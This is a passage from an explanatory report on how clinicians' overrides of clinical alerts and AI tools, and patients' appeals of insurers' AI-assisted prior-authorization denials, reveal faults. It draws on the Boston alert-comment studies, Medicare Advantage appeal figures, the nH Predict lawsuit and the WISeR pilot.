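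Nearly all the clinicians thought they would be liable if the patient came to harm, whatever the tool had recommended. Lawton and colleagues call this a "liability sink", by analogy with a heat sink, because the clinician absorbs blame that might belong partly to the developer. A clinician who follows the output still risks liability, but one who rejects it and turns out to be wrong has to explain in court why they ignored a warning.

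Experiments with mock jurors suggest that this worry is reasonable. In one, described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public judged radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants were more likely to hold the radiologist responsible if the AI had detected the abnormality, but less so when they also learned the AI's error rates. Clinicians therefore have a personal reason to want to know how often the system is wrong at their own hospital.

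Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a second experiment, with 282 participants. In both versions, the AI flagged a CT scan as abnormal and the radiologist concluded that there was no bleed. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the flag, 74.7% of participants found a failure in the duty of care. When the radiologist had read it both before and after the flag, 52.9% did, close to the 56.3% who found fault when no AI was involved, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*. A second reading apparently restores radiologists' legal protection, but it takes more time. Courts also don't see correct overrides, because a radiologist who rightly dismisses a false flag never has to defend the decision. The radiologist gets no credit for it either.

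Employers can add to the pressure, as Adam Hart found when the charge nurse told him to follow the sepsis alert. California Legislature's *AB2575* would ban employers from retaliating against health workers in this position and let the workers complain to the state's Labor Commissioner. The protection would apply whether they override an output or rely on it, according to California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Health Care Services* (2026). The bill would also require employers to explain a system's limits in writing, and would stop developers from escaping liability by arguing that a worker should have overridden the output. The union National Nurses United supported the bill, which the legislature had passed and sent to the governor by September 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025), a federal bill from October 2025, has a similar aim.

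Laws like these would make it safer for clinicians to override an output. They would do less for other patients, since an employer could respect every override without ever looking at the reasons.

Patients may unintentionally discourage clinicians from disagreeing with AI. The British project behind the mock consultations also asked a panel of patients to consider six scenarios in which a clinician used AI. Panel members said they would not know whom to trust if the two disagreed, and one expected to "lose confidence all round". They also thought less of a clinician who went against the AI. Lawton and colleagues recommend that clinicians use their discretion about whether to tell patients that AI informed a decision, partly because a disagreement could worry them. Not telling a patient about a disagreement may be kind, but it takes away one of the best grounds she could have for a challenge,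 which is that her own doctor thought the output was wrong.

### What angry comments revealed in Boston

When a clinician overrides an alert, the record system often provides a box for explaining why. At Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, nobody responsible for the alerts used to read these comments. Dinesh Banjara, a student researcher, was reviewing overrides when he noticed that some of the comments were furious. In 2019, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues checked whether the angry clinicians' complaints were justified and reported the results in *Cranky comments*.

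Over nearly 22 months, 282 alert rules fired at least once, and 120 of them received ten or more comments. The researchers sampled up to 50 comments on each of these 120 rules, 4,868 in total. One researcher compared the comments with the patients' charts and the rule's logic, and a second checked the conclusions. They called a rule broken if it had fired at least once contrary to its own logic, and improvable if it followed its logic but had at least once failed to account for something important in the chart. They found 62 broken rules and 13 improvable ones, so 75 of the 120 were faulty.

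A rule counted as faulty if it misfired even once, so the result does not mean that most alerts were wrong. The researchers did not examine another 162 rules because they had too few comments, and some of those were probably faulty too. The 75 faulty rules are 27% of all the rules that fired, and Aaron and colleagues regard this as a lower bound.

Few hospitals have time to check every rule this way, so the researchers tested three methods of choosing which to check first. The simplest ranked rules by the number of comments per firing. This did not work. Only eight of the top 20 rules were faulty, compared with the 12 or 13 expected from a random draw. Over the whole list, a faulty rule had a 48.7% chance of ranking above a sound one, compared with 50% if the order were random.

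One likely reason is that clinicians also comment on good alerts. *Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) gives examples from a flu vaccine reminder in Tennessee, including "patient declined" and "defer to primary team". A sound rule that often fires in such situations will collect many comments. A faulty rule may also have a low comment rate, because its constant misfires add to the number of firings that comments are divided by, and clinicians who see it every day may have given up complaining.

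The second method was to search the comments for frustration. The researchers listed words, phrases and punctuation that seemed to express it, added similar expressions they found in the search results, and removed any that mostly matched calm comments. Then they ranked the rules by the share of each rule's comments that matched the list. This time 16 of the top 20 were faulty, and a faulty rule had a 72.3% chance of ranking above a sound one. The third method, a statistical classifier trained on comments the researchers had labelled by hand, found 17 and took considerably more work.

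Anger probably helps identify faulty alerts because clinicians lose their temper when an alert contradicts something they can see in the chart. One clinician answered an alert recommending a beta blocker with "He is on beta blocker!" The patient was taking carvedilol, which the drug database filed under a slightly different class that the rule did not include. When a patient declines a flu vaccine, the clinician has no reason to be angry at the alert. Still, chance alone would give 12 or 13 out of 20, so 16 is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers also built their list from the same hospital group's comments, so it might do less well elsewhere.

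An alert for digoxin shows how a clinician's comment can lead to a repair. Digoxin is a heart drug that becomes more dangerous when a patient's potassium is low. The alert was meant to warn clinicians if a patient on digoxin had a potassium level below 3.0 or had not had a potassium test in the past 90 days. One clinician replied "Inappropriate warning as K [potassium] is 4.3". Another complained that the alert reported no potassium on file when the patient had been tested. Both clinicians made factual claims that a reviewer could check.

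The reviewer found that the alert fired when the potassium field contained text, such as "hemolyzed", instead of a number. Laboratories enter "hemolyzed" when red blood cells have burst in the sample and spoiled the reading. The hospital group's own team then rewrote the rule to fire only for a numeric result below 3.0, and alerts fell from 977 a week to 474.

If that description of the new rule is complete, the alert would no longer appear for patients on digoxin who have no recent potassium test, because they have no numeric result. These patients are one of the two groups the alert was written for. Some of the 503 alerts that disappeared each week might therefore have been useful, and clinicians would have been unlikely to write in and ask for them back.

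Another repair fixed a localised failure. A reminder to check the blood level of cyclosporine, an immunosuppressant, also fired for patients who were using it as eye drops and did not need the test. "Cyclosporine is eye drops!" a clinician objected. After the team excluded eye drops, the total number of alerts hardly changed. The fault affected too few patients to show up in the overall figures, but the comments showed which patients were affected and why.

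Comments can also expose a rule that has been wrong since it was installed. A sudden change in the number of alerts can reveal a new fault, but a rule that has always misfired at the same rate produces no such change. Partners began sending its alert team a daily email of all the comments from the previous 24 hours, with the angry ones highlighted. The comments averaged 25 characters, so reading them all was feasible. Unusually, the team could also edit the rules itself, without having to persuade a vendor.

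### The alerts that nobody missed

Three years earlier, several of the same researchers had investigated four malfunctions at Brigham and Women's Hospital, which belongs to the Partners group. Two had produced unwanted alerts and two had made alerts disappear (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016, *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*).

| Fault | What clinicians saw | How it came to light | How long it lasted |
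|---|---|---|---|
| A software upgrade disrupted all reminders | A flood of irrelevant alerts | Many users reported it at once | A few days |
| A drug database stopped recognising antiplatelet drugs | Advice to start a drug the patient was already taking | Users reported it almost at once | 19 days |
| The internal code for amiodarone changed | No thyroid-test alert for new patients | A researcher's demonstration failed | November 2009 to February 2013 |
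| Someone edited the lead-screening rule, apparently by mistake | No lead-test alert for two-year-olds | Researchers plotted the alert's history | 850 days |

The upgrade caused about 859,000 extra alerts. The record of one healthy two-month-old boy showed alerts for a mammogram, a Pap smear and a cholesterol test, errors that any clinician would notice.

The amiodarone fault was much harder to see. Amiodarone treats irregular heart rhythms and can damage the thyroid, so the alert recommended a thyroid test for anyone who had taken it for at least a year without a test in the past year. In November 2009 the drug's code in the record system changed from 40 to 7099, but the rule kept checking for 40. Existing patients kept the old code and continued to trigger the alert. New patients would not have triggered it in their first year even if the rule had worked. The fault therefore had no visible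 effect for a year, after which the alerts gradually became rarer as new patients replaced old ones.

In February 2013, one of the researchers tried to show this alert while demonstrating the system, and it did not appear. The hospital's team fixed the rule the next day. The researchers estimate that about 9,800 of 33,300 alerts had failed to appear. Fewer patients were affected, because the same alert can appear several times for one person.

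The discovery prompted the researchers to plot the history of all 201 active alerts, and they found the lead-screening failure. Massachusetts requires regular lead tests for young children. Someone had added conditions about gender and smoking status to the rule for two-year-olds without specifying which values to match, so the rule never fired and about 177,000 alerts were never issued. The alerts for children aged one, three and four still worked, so paediatricians kept seeing lead reminders and had little reason to suspect a gap. Someone eventually removed the extra conditions, again without a note in the change log, and the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to work out what had happened.

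Wright and colleagues compare missing alerts to the Sherlock Holmes story in which the clue is a dog that did not bark. To notice a missing alert, a clinician has to know both that the patient needs the test and that the software should have flagged it. Clinicians who remember that the test is due simply order it, and those who forget don't know there is anything to report. Automation bias makes this worse, because people who trust a system to warn them tend to check less for themselves.

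Four cases are too few to show how common silent failures are compared with visible ones. The researchers also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, who oversee clinical software at American hospitals. Twenty-seven had experienced at least one malfunction, and 24 said user reports were one way they had found malfunctions. None was totally confident that their hospital could prevent or catch every malfunction before it reached users. The sample was small and self-selected, but if hospitals learn of malfunctions mainly from users, they will know mostly about the visible ones.

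This imbalance could also distort the repairs. Clinicians complain about alerts they did not want, so a team that works through the complaints will mostly remove alerts or narrow their conditions. Each change may be sensible, but after enough of them the system could miss patients it used to catch, and the falling number of complaints would look like success. A hospital needs another way to check what its alerts miss, such as automated monitoring of alert volumes.

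Both Boston studies concern fixed rules, and apart from the small survey, all the evidence comes from one hospital group. The findings may not fully apply to machine learning. Aaron and colleagues could call a rule broken because they could compare its behaviour with its written logic. A model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis at 12% has no such logic, and even a good model can make a wrong prediction. Clinicians can still point out that the model has the wrong potassium result, but it is much harder to tell from one patient that 12% should have been 30%. The asymmetry between visible and silent failures seems more likely to apply to machine learning, since it depends on what people can see rather than how the software works.

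### How few overrides come with a usable reason

Comments at some hospitals are less informative than those in Boston. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined two and a half years of medication alerts at two hospitals in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. Physicians overrode 4.2 million alerts, or 95.2% of the total. The system asked them to choose a reason from a menu and then let them type one.

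Physicians typed a comment for fewer than 0.5% of overrides. Of those 13,461 comments, 68% were meaningless, such as a single letter or "Gjgfh", which leaves about one intelligible comment per thousand overrides. The menu was not much more helpful. Physicians chose "no overridden reason selected" for 37.7% of overrides and "physician approved override", which only repeats that an override took place, for another 43.4%.

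The volume of alerts probably explains much of this. Inpatient doctors saw 323 alerts for every 100 drugs they ordered, and most alerts in the two hospitals warned about duplicate drugs. When a doctor combined tablets of different strengths to make up one dose, the system could count them as duplicates. Doctors who have to dismiss three alerts for each prescription are unlikely to write a thoughtful note about any of them. A hospital that wants better comments might do best to start by showing fewer alerts.

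An override is hard to interpret when the clinician gives no reason. Two pharmacists reviewed a sample of 307 overrides and judged 79% appropriate, even though about 80% of the alerts had appeared as designed. In many cases, both the alert and the override were therefore defensible. The lowest approval rate was for alerts about newly recorded drug allergies, where the pharmacists judged only 16 of 37 overrides appropriate. A high override rate therefore doesn't prove that an alert is bad, and switching it off for that reason might remove an alert that patients need.

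Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, explain why a doctor and an AI system can disagree without either being at fault. In their example, a 75-year-old has a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners because that worked best for similar patients. The doctor prefers to monitor the patient, who is stable and afraid of bleeding again after a bad experience. Guidelines allow either choice. The paper criticises simple rules such as deferring to the system, overruling it or asking a second doctor, and argues that the right response depends on what the disagreement is about. This also matters when a hospital reviews overrides to look for faults. It should begin with comments that dispute a fact, such as "K is 4.3" (a potassium level), rather than those that reflect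 a difference in judgement, such as a note that the patient fears bleeding.

Generative tools may leave even less of a record when clinicians disagree with them. The assistant in the Spanish simulation displayed its suggestions on the screen, and the doctors could ignore them without being asked for a reason. AI scribes, which draft the clinical note from a recording of the consultation, have a similar problem. A doctor who finds an invented symptom in the draft will probably delete it and see the next patient, because correcting an error is quicker than reporting it.

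A feedback button would also let the doctor report the error, but there seem to be few published figures on how often clinicians press such buttons or what happens when they do. The Saudi experience with optional text boxes is not encouraging. The doctors' corrections might be a better source. If a hospital kept each draft and compared it with the note the doctor signed, it could see what doctors keep deleting, with no extra work for them. The comparison would still miss errors that the doctor overlooked.

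### From comments to repairs

Large hospitals soon collect too many comments to read. Vanderbilt University Medical Center, the Tennessee hospital with the flu vaccine reminder, collected 85,886 in a year. Liu and colleagues tested whether GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, could summarise them. They chose eight alerts with a total of 3,919 comments. For each alert, two physicians and GPT-4 each summarised the reasons clinicians gave for overriding it. Five specialists then rated the summaries on a five-point scale without knowing their source.

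GPT-4's summaries scored 3.4 for completeness, compared with 2.7 for the physicians'. The two were rated about the same on clarity, accuracy and usefulness, and the specialists found no invented content. Today's models are much more capable, so their ability to summarise is unlikely to limit a hospital. But GPT-4 was prompted for the key reasons, and completeness was the lowest score for both the model and the physicians. A summary of the main reasons for overriding a cyclosporine alert might well leave out a few complaints about eye drops. To find localised failures, a hospital would do better to ask the model for any comments, however rare, that contradict the facts in the alert.

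The experiment also did not test whether the summaries led to better alerts. A slower method at Vanderbilt, the "Clickbusters" programme, put alerts through a ten-step review by clinicians and specialists and cut unnecessary ones by 15%.

In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 1,500 alerts that interrupt clinicians at work at Mayo Clinic. Eleven of these alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides in the first six months of 2023. The researchers consulted a panel of more than 30 clinicians, managers and technical staff about the list.

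Eight of the 11 alerts had been unpopular throughout, and clinicians overrode them 95% of the time on average. The panel could usually explain why. For example, one reminder to verify a patient's medicines reached physicians before the pharmacists had finished their part of the job. But several of the eight existed to meet legal or accreditation requirements, so the hospital was not free to remove them, even though clinicians objected in large numbers and the hospital understood why.

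Overrides of the other three alerts had risen sharply. One warned staff when a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection. Its overrides jumped in April 2023, mostly at a single location. The panel did not recognise the alert, so the researchers convened two smaller groups. The technical group found no error in the logic and no recent change to the software. Clinical staff and managers from the affected site explained that Mayo had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks at around that time. The alert had also begun as a tool for infection-control administrators, and someone had later changed it to interrupt nurses and doctors.

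## What do insurance appeals reveal about AI-assisted denials?

Doctors can usually override a hospital's AI system when they disagree with it, but to challenge an insurer's refusal to pay, they have to appeal or help the patient appeal. Appeals leave better records than overrides because each one has a date and an outcome, and many American insurers must publish some of the totals. In these totals, Medicare's private insurers reverse most of the denials that people appeal. The totals are much less informative about AI, because people appeal only a minority of denials and the totals do not separate the denials in which AI played a part.

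### How a request becomes a denial

Most of the evidence comes from Medicare Advantage, the part of Medicare that private insurers run. Nearly all its members need prior authorization for some services, most often expensive ones such as chemotherapy and stays in hospitals or nursing facilities. Insurers decided almost 53 million requests in 2024, or 1.7 per member, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, an American health policy research organisation.

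A doctor's office sends codes for the diagnosis and proposed service to the insurer, usually with clinical notes. The insurer or its contractor checks the request against its coverage criteria. AI can pick the relevant facts out of the notes, approve requests that clearly meet the criteria and route the rest to a nurse or doctor. It can also predict how much care someone will need, as nH Predict does.

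Some companies say they automate only approvals. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* quotes Cohere Health, which reviews requests in Texas under the WISeR pilot, as saying its technology is "never used to deny care but rather to automate approvals". Such software can still contribute to a wrong denial. For example, it might overlook a scan result that would have qualified a patient for automatic approval. The request would then go to a human reviewer, who may be in a hurry and may know that the software did not approve it. If the reviewer also misses the scan result, the insurer will record the denial as a human decision.

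Several states have passed laws to keep a person in charge of denials. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a licensed physician or other qualified professional to decide that care is not medically necessary. Insurers' software there must use information about the patient's own circumstances, not only group data, and insurers must periodically review its performance. Since September 2025, Texas has barred review companies from using an automated system to make an adverse decision, even in part. Arizona has required a medical director to review each such denial personally since July 2026.

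California's rule on group data seems directly relevant to nH Predict, which compares a patient with millions of others. But the rule does not protect the patients in that dispute, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage. State insurance laws also generally do not apply to self-funded plans, in which employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves. These plans cover most workers with insurance through a private employer, and KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) points out that there is no public data on their prior authorization decisions. Medicare separately requires a suitable health professional to review denials made on medical grounds.

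Requiring human review does not guarantee that the reviewer will look closely at each claim. A lawsuit against Cigna, another large insurer, alleges that a system called PxDx let its doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. Cigna has said that PxDx is simple sorting software, not AI, and that the software reviews claims only after treatment. In October 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

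### The levels of appeal

If an insurer denies a doctor's request, the doctor can often talk to one of the insurer's doctors or send more documents. The first formal appeal goes to the insurer. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its denial, it must send the case to an independent reviewer, even if the patient doesn't ask. A patient who loses there can appeal to an administrative law judge, then the Medicare Appeals Council and finally a federal court.

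Other kinds of insurance put more of the burden on the patient. People with Affordable Care Act (ACA) marketplace plans can get an outside review, but they have to request it. Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, also has no automatic outside medical review when one of its private plans upholds a denial, but patients can ask for a state hearing.

The later stages of an appeal take time that a patient leaving hospital may not have. While the appeal runs, someone who needs a bed in a nursing facility this week can pay for it themselves, go home without the care or stay in hospital. The insurer may therefore agree to pay only after the patient has gone without the care.

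### How often appeals succeed

In June 2026 the Office of Inspector General at the US health department (HHS OIG) published a study of requests to admit patients to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. It used June 2024 data from 19 Medicare Advantage insurers. These insurers covered about 86% of all Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed (2026), which represents clinicians who work in such facilities.

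The insurers denied 12% of the requests, and patients or their providers appealed 18% of the denials. The insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials, according to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). NaviHealth, the developer of nH Predict, received half of all requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that did their own reviews and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's appealed denials.

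The pattern across all services is similar but less extreme. In 2023, Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 6.4% of requests (a partial denial might approve ten of 14 therapy sessions), and patients or providers appealed 11.7% of those denials. In 2024, insurers denied 7.7% of requests, people appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials that were appealed.

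In 2025, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of requests and reversed 67% of appealed denials, according to KFF. Comparing these figures with earlier ones doesn't reliably show that insurers have become much stricter, because KFF compiled them differently. The earlier figures are totals that nearly all insurers reported to the government. The 2025 figures come from percentages that the six largest insurers posted on their own websites, and they cover only standard requests, with urgent ones counted separately. KFF weighted the percentages by each insurer's membership, not its number of requests.

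This last difference alone can raise the denial rate. In 2024 UnitedHealth received 1.0 requests per member and denied 12.8%, while Elevance received 3.0 and denied 4.2%. If the two had equal membership, they would together have denied 6.4% of their requests, but averaging their rates by membership would give 8.5% for the same decisions.

Reversal rates also vary widely between services and programmes. A second HHS OIG report, summarised by the American Hospital Association (AHA), covered long-term care hospitals and inpatient rehabilitation.

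| Type of request | Period | Appealed denials reversed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, skilled nursing facility | June 2024 | 95% | HHS OIG |
| Medicare Advantage, inpatient rehabilitation | 2024 | 43% | AHA |
| Medicare Advantage, long-term care hospital | 2024 | 36% | AHA |
| Medicare Advantage, all services | 2024 | 80.7% | KFF |
| Medicare Advantage, standard requests, six large insurers | 2025 | 67% | KFF |
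| Medicaid private plans, standard requests | 2025 | 47% | KFF |
| ACA marketplace plans, standard requests | 2025 | 43% | KFF |
| Traditional Medicare, selected services | Fiscal year 2022 | 28.7% | KFF |

### From reversed denials to wrong denials

The 95% overturn rate covers only the denials that patients appealed. At the HHS OIG percentages, insurers would deny 120 of every 1,000 requests for a nursing facility. Patients would appeal about 22 of those denials and win about 21. The other 98 would stand because nobody challenged them, and the appeals provide no direct information about whether those denials were right.

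Let *a* be the share of denials that people appeal, *v* the share of those appeals that succeed, and *u* the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. If every appeal is decided correctly, the share of all denials that were wrong is *av* + (1 − *a*)*u*. With *a* at 0.18 and *v* at 0.95, this comes to 0.17 + 0.82*u*. The published figures are therefore compatible with any total from 17%, if every unappealed denial was right, to 99%, if every one was wrong.

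A 2022 HHS OIG report is a better guide to how often denials are wrong, because its reviewers sampled denials whether or not anyone had appealed. The sample came from denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers issued during one week in June 2019. The reviewers found that 13% of the prior authorization denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. This is lower than the 17% minimum for nursing facilities, but the two figures don't conflict, because the OIG sample covered all kinds of service and was five years older.

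Figures for all services in 2019 make a fairer comparison. People appealed 7.5% of denials that year and won more than 80% of the appeals, so insurers reversed at least 6% of all denials. If 13% of all denials were wrong, then only about 8% of the unappealed ones were. This suggests that appealed denials were about ten times as likely to be wrong as the rest. The estimate is rough because it combines a one-week sample with figures for the whole year and treats a reversal as equivalent to an expert's judgement that the denial was wrong.

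Selection could explain a gap of that size. An appeal takes effort, so doctors and patients will tend to pursue the cases they expect to win. Some wrong denials also go unchallenged because the patient is too ill to appeal, doesn't know how or assumes the insurer is right. Medicare Advantage insurers issued 4.1 million denials in 2024, and about 3.6 million of them were not appealed. Even if only 8% of those were wrong, that would be about 290,000 wrong denials.

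Missing paperwork can also raise the overturn rate. If a doctor's office forgets to attach the scan that justifies a procedure, the insurer may reasonably refuse the request and then approve it on appeal once the scan arrives. The reversal doesn't show that the reviewer made a mistake. But if the office sent the scan and the insurer's system lost it, as happened with the physiotherapy records in the earlier example, the reversal points to a fault. An insurer would have to record why it reversed each denial to tell these cases apart.

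A third possible reason is Medicare Advantage's automatic independent review. According to KFF, HHS OIG has suggested that this encourages insurers to look closely at their denials first. An insurer that expects the independent reviewer to overturn a denial may choose to reverse it first. That would help explain why overturn rates are lower in Medicaid and the ACA marketplaces, which lack automatic review.

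Automatic review cannot explain why the reversal rate is so high for nursing facilities. Medicare Advantage denials for inpatient rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals face the same independent review, yet insurers reverse fewer than half of those on appeal. Missing paperwork presumably affects all three, so it probably doesn't explain the difference either. Initial reviews of nursing facility requests may be worse, or insurers may be less willing to reverse denials of more expensive care.

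UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed nursing facility denials, according to *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* from Becker's. When an insurer reverses nearly every denial that is appealed, a successful appeal reveals little about the merits of an individual case, but the high reversal rate raises the question of why the insurer issued these denials. HHS OIG concluded that some patients had initially been refused medically necessary care, and it was also concerned about the denials that nobody appealed.

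### Why the figures cannot isolate AI

None of these data identify which denials involved AI, and the figures for naviHealth are not a reliable substitute. NaviHealth had a higher denial rate than other reviewers, and insurers reversed nearly all its appealed denials. But insurers also reversed most appealed denials from other reviewers, about 92% if patients appealed at similar rates whoever did the first review. The study also concerned admission to a nursing facility, while Gene Lokken's family is suing over a decision to stop paying after he had been admitted.

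The study found one pattern that could be a localised failure. Insurers and their contractors denied 40% of requests for skilled care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% for everyone else. The difference may be justified, for example because these residents already receive some nursing, or it may result from unfair criteria, software or reviewer decisions. It isn't visible in the overall denial rate of 12%. HHS OIG found it because it had data on individual requests.

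HHS OIG recommended that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, regularly collect such data, including the type of service and the contractor. It also asked CMS to find out why denial rates for nursing home residents were so high. CMS neither accepted nor rejected the recommendations on nursing facility denials. It has begun a voluntary pilot in which insurers submit more detailed data, and plans to require this from 2027.

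Even detailed data by service would not show where insurers used AI unless they had to report it. According to KFF in August 2026, a bill on prior authorization in Medicare Advantage would require insurers to report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI. The House passed the bill on 2 December and sent it to the Senate, according to News India Times' *House Passes Rep. Ami Bera-Led Bipartisan Legislation To Improve Healthcare Access*. These reports would be more useful if they also covered requests that AI had declined to approve before a person denied them.

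### What insurers do with the appeals they lose

Unlike the public, an insurer knows which software handled a request, what the software recommended, who reviewed the request and how any appeal ended. If it grouped the denials overturned on appeal by service, hospital and software version, it could find clusters of errors and correct them. Hardly any public evidence shows whether insurers do this, but the lawsuit over nH Predict may produce some.

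The claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" comes from the complaint in that case. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth reversed about 90% of the denials that patients appealed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If each patient had one denial, fewer than two in every 1,000 denials would have been reversed on appeal. Even if the allegation is accurate, the error rate across all denials could be almost anything.

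HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry, reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. If so, they had a strong reason not to act on evidence that a prediction was wrong. The target could also have made the predictions look more accurate than they were, because a patient's stay tends to end when the insurer stops paying, so ending payment around the projected day would make the stay match the projection.

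The court has not decided whether UnitedHealth did anything wrong. In February 2025 the judge let the plaintiffs pursue their claim that the company broke its promises about how it would make coverage decisions. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over information about how it built nH Predict, whether it intended the tool to replace doctors, and who sat on its internal AI review board. As of October 2026, the court had not decided whether the case could proceed on behalf of all affected members. Humana faces a similar suit over the same tool.

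In October 2024 a Senate subcommittee published an investigation into how Medicare Advantage insurers handle care after a hospital stay. The subcommittee accused them of replacing medical judgement with "a calculation about financial gain" (quoted in Mondaq's *Medicare's New AI Payment Review Model*). It also described a UnitedHealthcare working group that met in December 2022 to explore whether machine learning could predict which denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. The subcommittee did not establish that the company used such a model.

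An insurer that could predict which denials would probably be overturned on appeal could approve those requests immediately, which would be a good way to learn from past mistakes. It could also predict which patients were unlikely to appeal and deny their requests at little risk. Both models would need the same records of past appeals, so an outsider could not tell an insurer's purpose from the data it collected.

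Unappealed denials also matter when insurers train AI on their past decisions. The health law scholar Michelle Mello and her colleagues at Stanford have warned that such AI may learn to repeat an insurer's wrongful denials. An insurer could relabel the denials it reversed before training on them, which would correct 21 records in the example of 1,000 requests. The 98 unappealed denials would remain in the data as examples of requests to refuse, including any that were wrong. If people in one group seldom appeal, hardly any of the errors affecting that group would be corrected.

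### The case for prior authorization

Insurers and CMS argue that prior authorization protects patients as well as budgets. CMS says in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* that unnecessary procedures can cause pain, bleeding and infection, and that some providers bill Medicare for expensive services their patients do not need. The agency has some reason to worry about abuse, since Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, which doctors use on chronic wounds, rose nearly 700% in two years, according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*.

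Insurers can also point out that they approve more than 90% of Medicare Advantage requests in full, and that AI may help them approve requests faster. The median standard request took about a day in 2025. In June 2025 a group of insurers promised to approve more requests in real time by 2027. Insurers could also argue that a high overturn rate shows the appeals process is working as it should.

These are good arguments for checking some requests and for automating approvals, but they are weaker as a defence of the denials themselves. A patient whose insurer wrongly refuses to cover a nursing facility does not benefit when it quickly approves someone else's scan. Appeals correct 95% of the denials that are challenged, but they are of limited help because 82% of denials are never appealed.

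### Paying companies for denials under WISeR

WISeR has brought these problems to traditional Medicare, where prior authorization used to be uncommon. CMS has assigned one technology company to each of six states to review requests for 13 types of service, including spinal injections, nerve stimulators and, in some states, skin substitutes. A doctor can skip prior authorization, but the company will review the claim after the treatment and before Medicare pays.

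The companies earn money only when they refuse a request. According to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), CMS takes the average amount Medicare spends on the service in that area and deducts a share for claims it would have refused anyway. The company gets 25% of what remains, multiplied by 100%, 95% or 90% depending on its quality score.

Suppose a procedure normally costs Medicare $2,000 and the discount is 10%. The company would earn 25% of $1,800, or $450, for refusing it. The worst possible quality score would reduce that by $45, to $405. This seems a weak deterrent, although CMS can also withhold payment, demand a corrective action plan or expel a company from the pilot for poor performance.

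Other rules do more to discourage wrong refusals. A doctor can resubmit a request as many times as necessary, and the company must pay for each review but can be paid only once per patient for a given service. If the company approves a resubmission within 120 days, or if the patient or doctor later wins an appeal, it loses the payment, and CMS takes back any money already paid. CMS also audits the decisions and requires a clinician to review every refusal, as CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* explains.

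This gives companies a clearer reason to care about lost appeals than Medicare Advantage insurers may have. But it works only if someone pursues the case, because the company loses money on a wrong refusal when a doctor keeps resubmitting but earns $450 when the doctor gives up.

Formal appeals are also harder to use than they seem. Under WISeR, only a denied claim can be appealed, and there is no claim until the patient has had the treatment. Someone whose request fails must either persuade the company on resubmission or have the procedure knowing that she might have to pay for it. A patient who forgoes the procedure because of that risk cannot appeal.

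Past experience suggests that appeals will recover few of these payments. In fiscal year 2022, traditional Medicare denied about 72,000 prior authorization requests for other services. Appeals reversed 1,323 of these, or 1.8%, according to KFF. If the same happens under WISeR, most errors will have to be corrected through resubmissions.

The pilot may also reduce care without any denial. Bill Curry, a cattle farmer in Oklahoma, used to drive two and a half hours each quarter for a back pain injection. CBS News reports that after WISeR began, he had to make extra trips for preapproval. When his clinic asked him to come in once more to fill out a form, he didn't go. A patient who drops out at this point does not appear in any count of denials or appeals.

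Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country over the program's first six months. Spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other affected services by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the lost care was wasteful or necessary. Some of the decline may be what CMS intended. Appeals will not show whether the care was necessary, because doctors cannot appeal requests they never submitted.

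### What complaints about WISeR achieved

Doctors complained about WISeR almost immediately, and their complaints reached CMS, which had the power to act. CMS wrote to four of the six companies between January and March 2026. The letters became public in October through a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group.

Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes what CMS found at three companies. In New Jersey, Genzeon had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, although it was supposed to decide within three. In Arizona, Zyter had sent no decision letters, and CMS thought it might lack adequate processes for handling complaints. In Washington, Virtix Health had sent blank or incomplete letters, and CMS noted "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether the company was following the rules.

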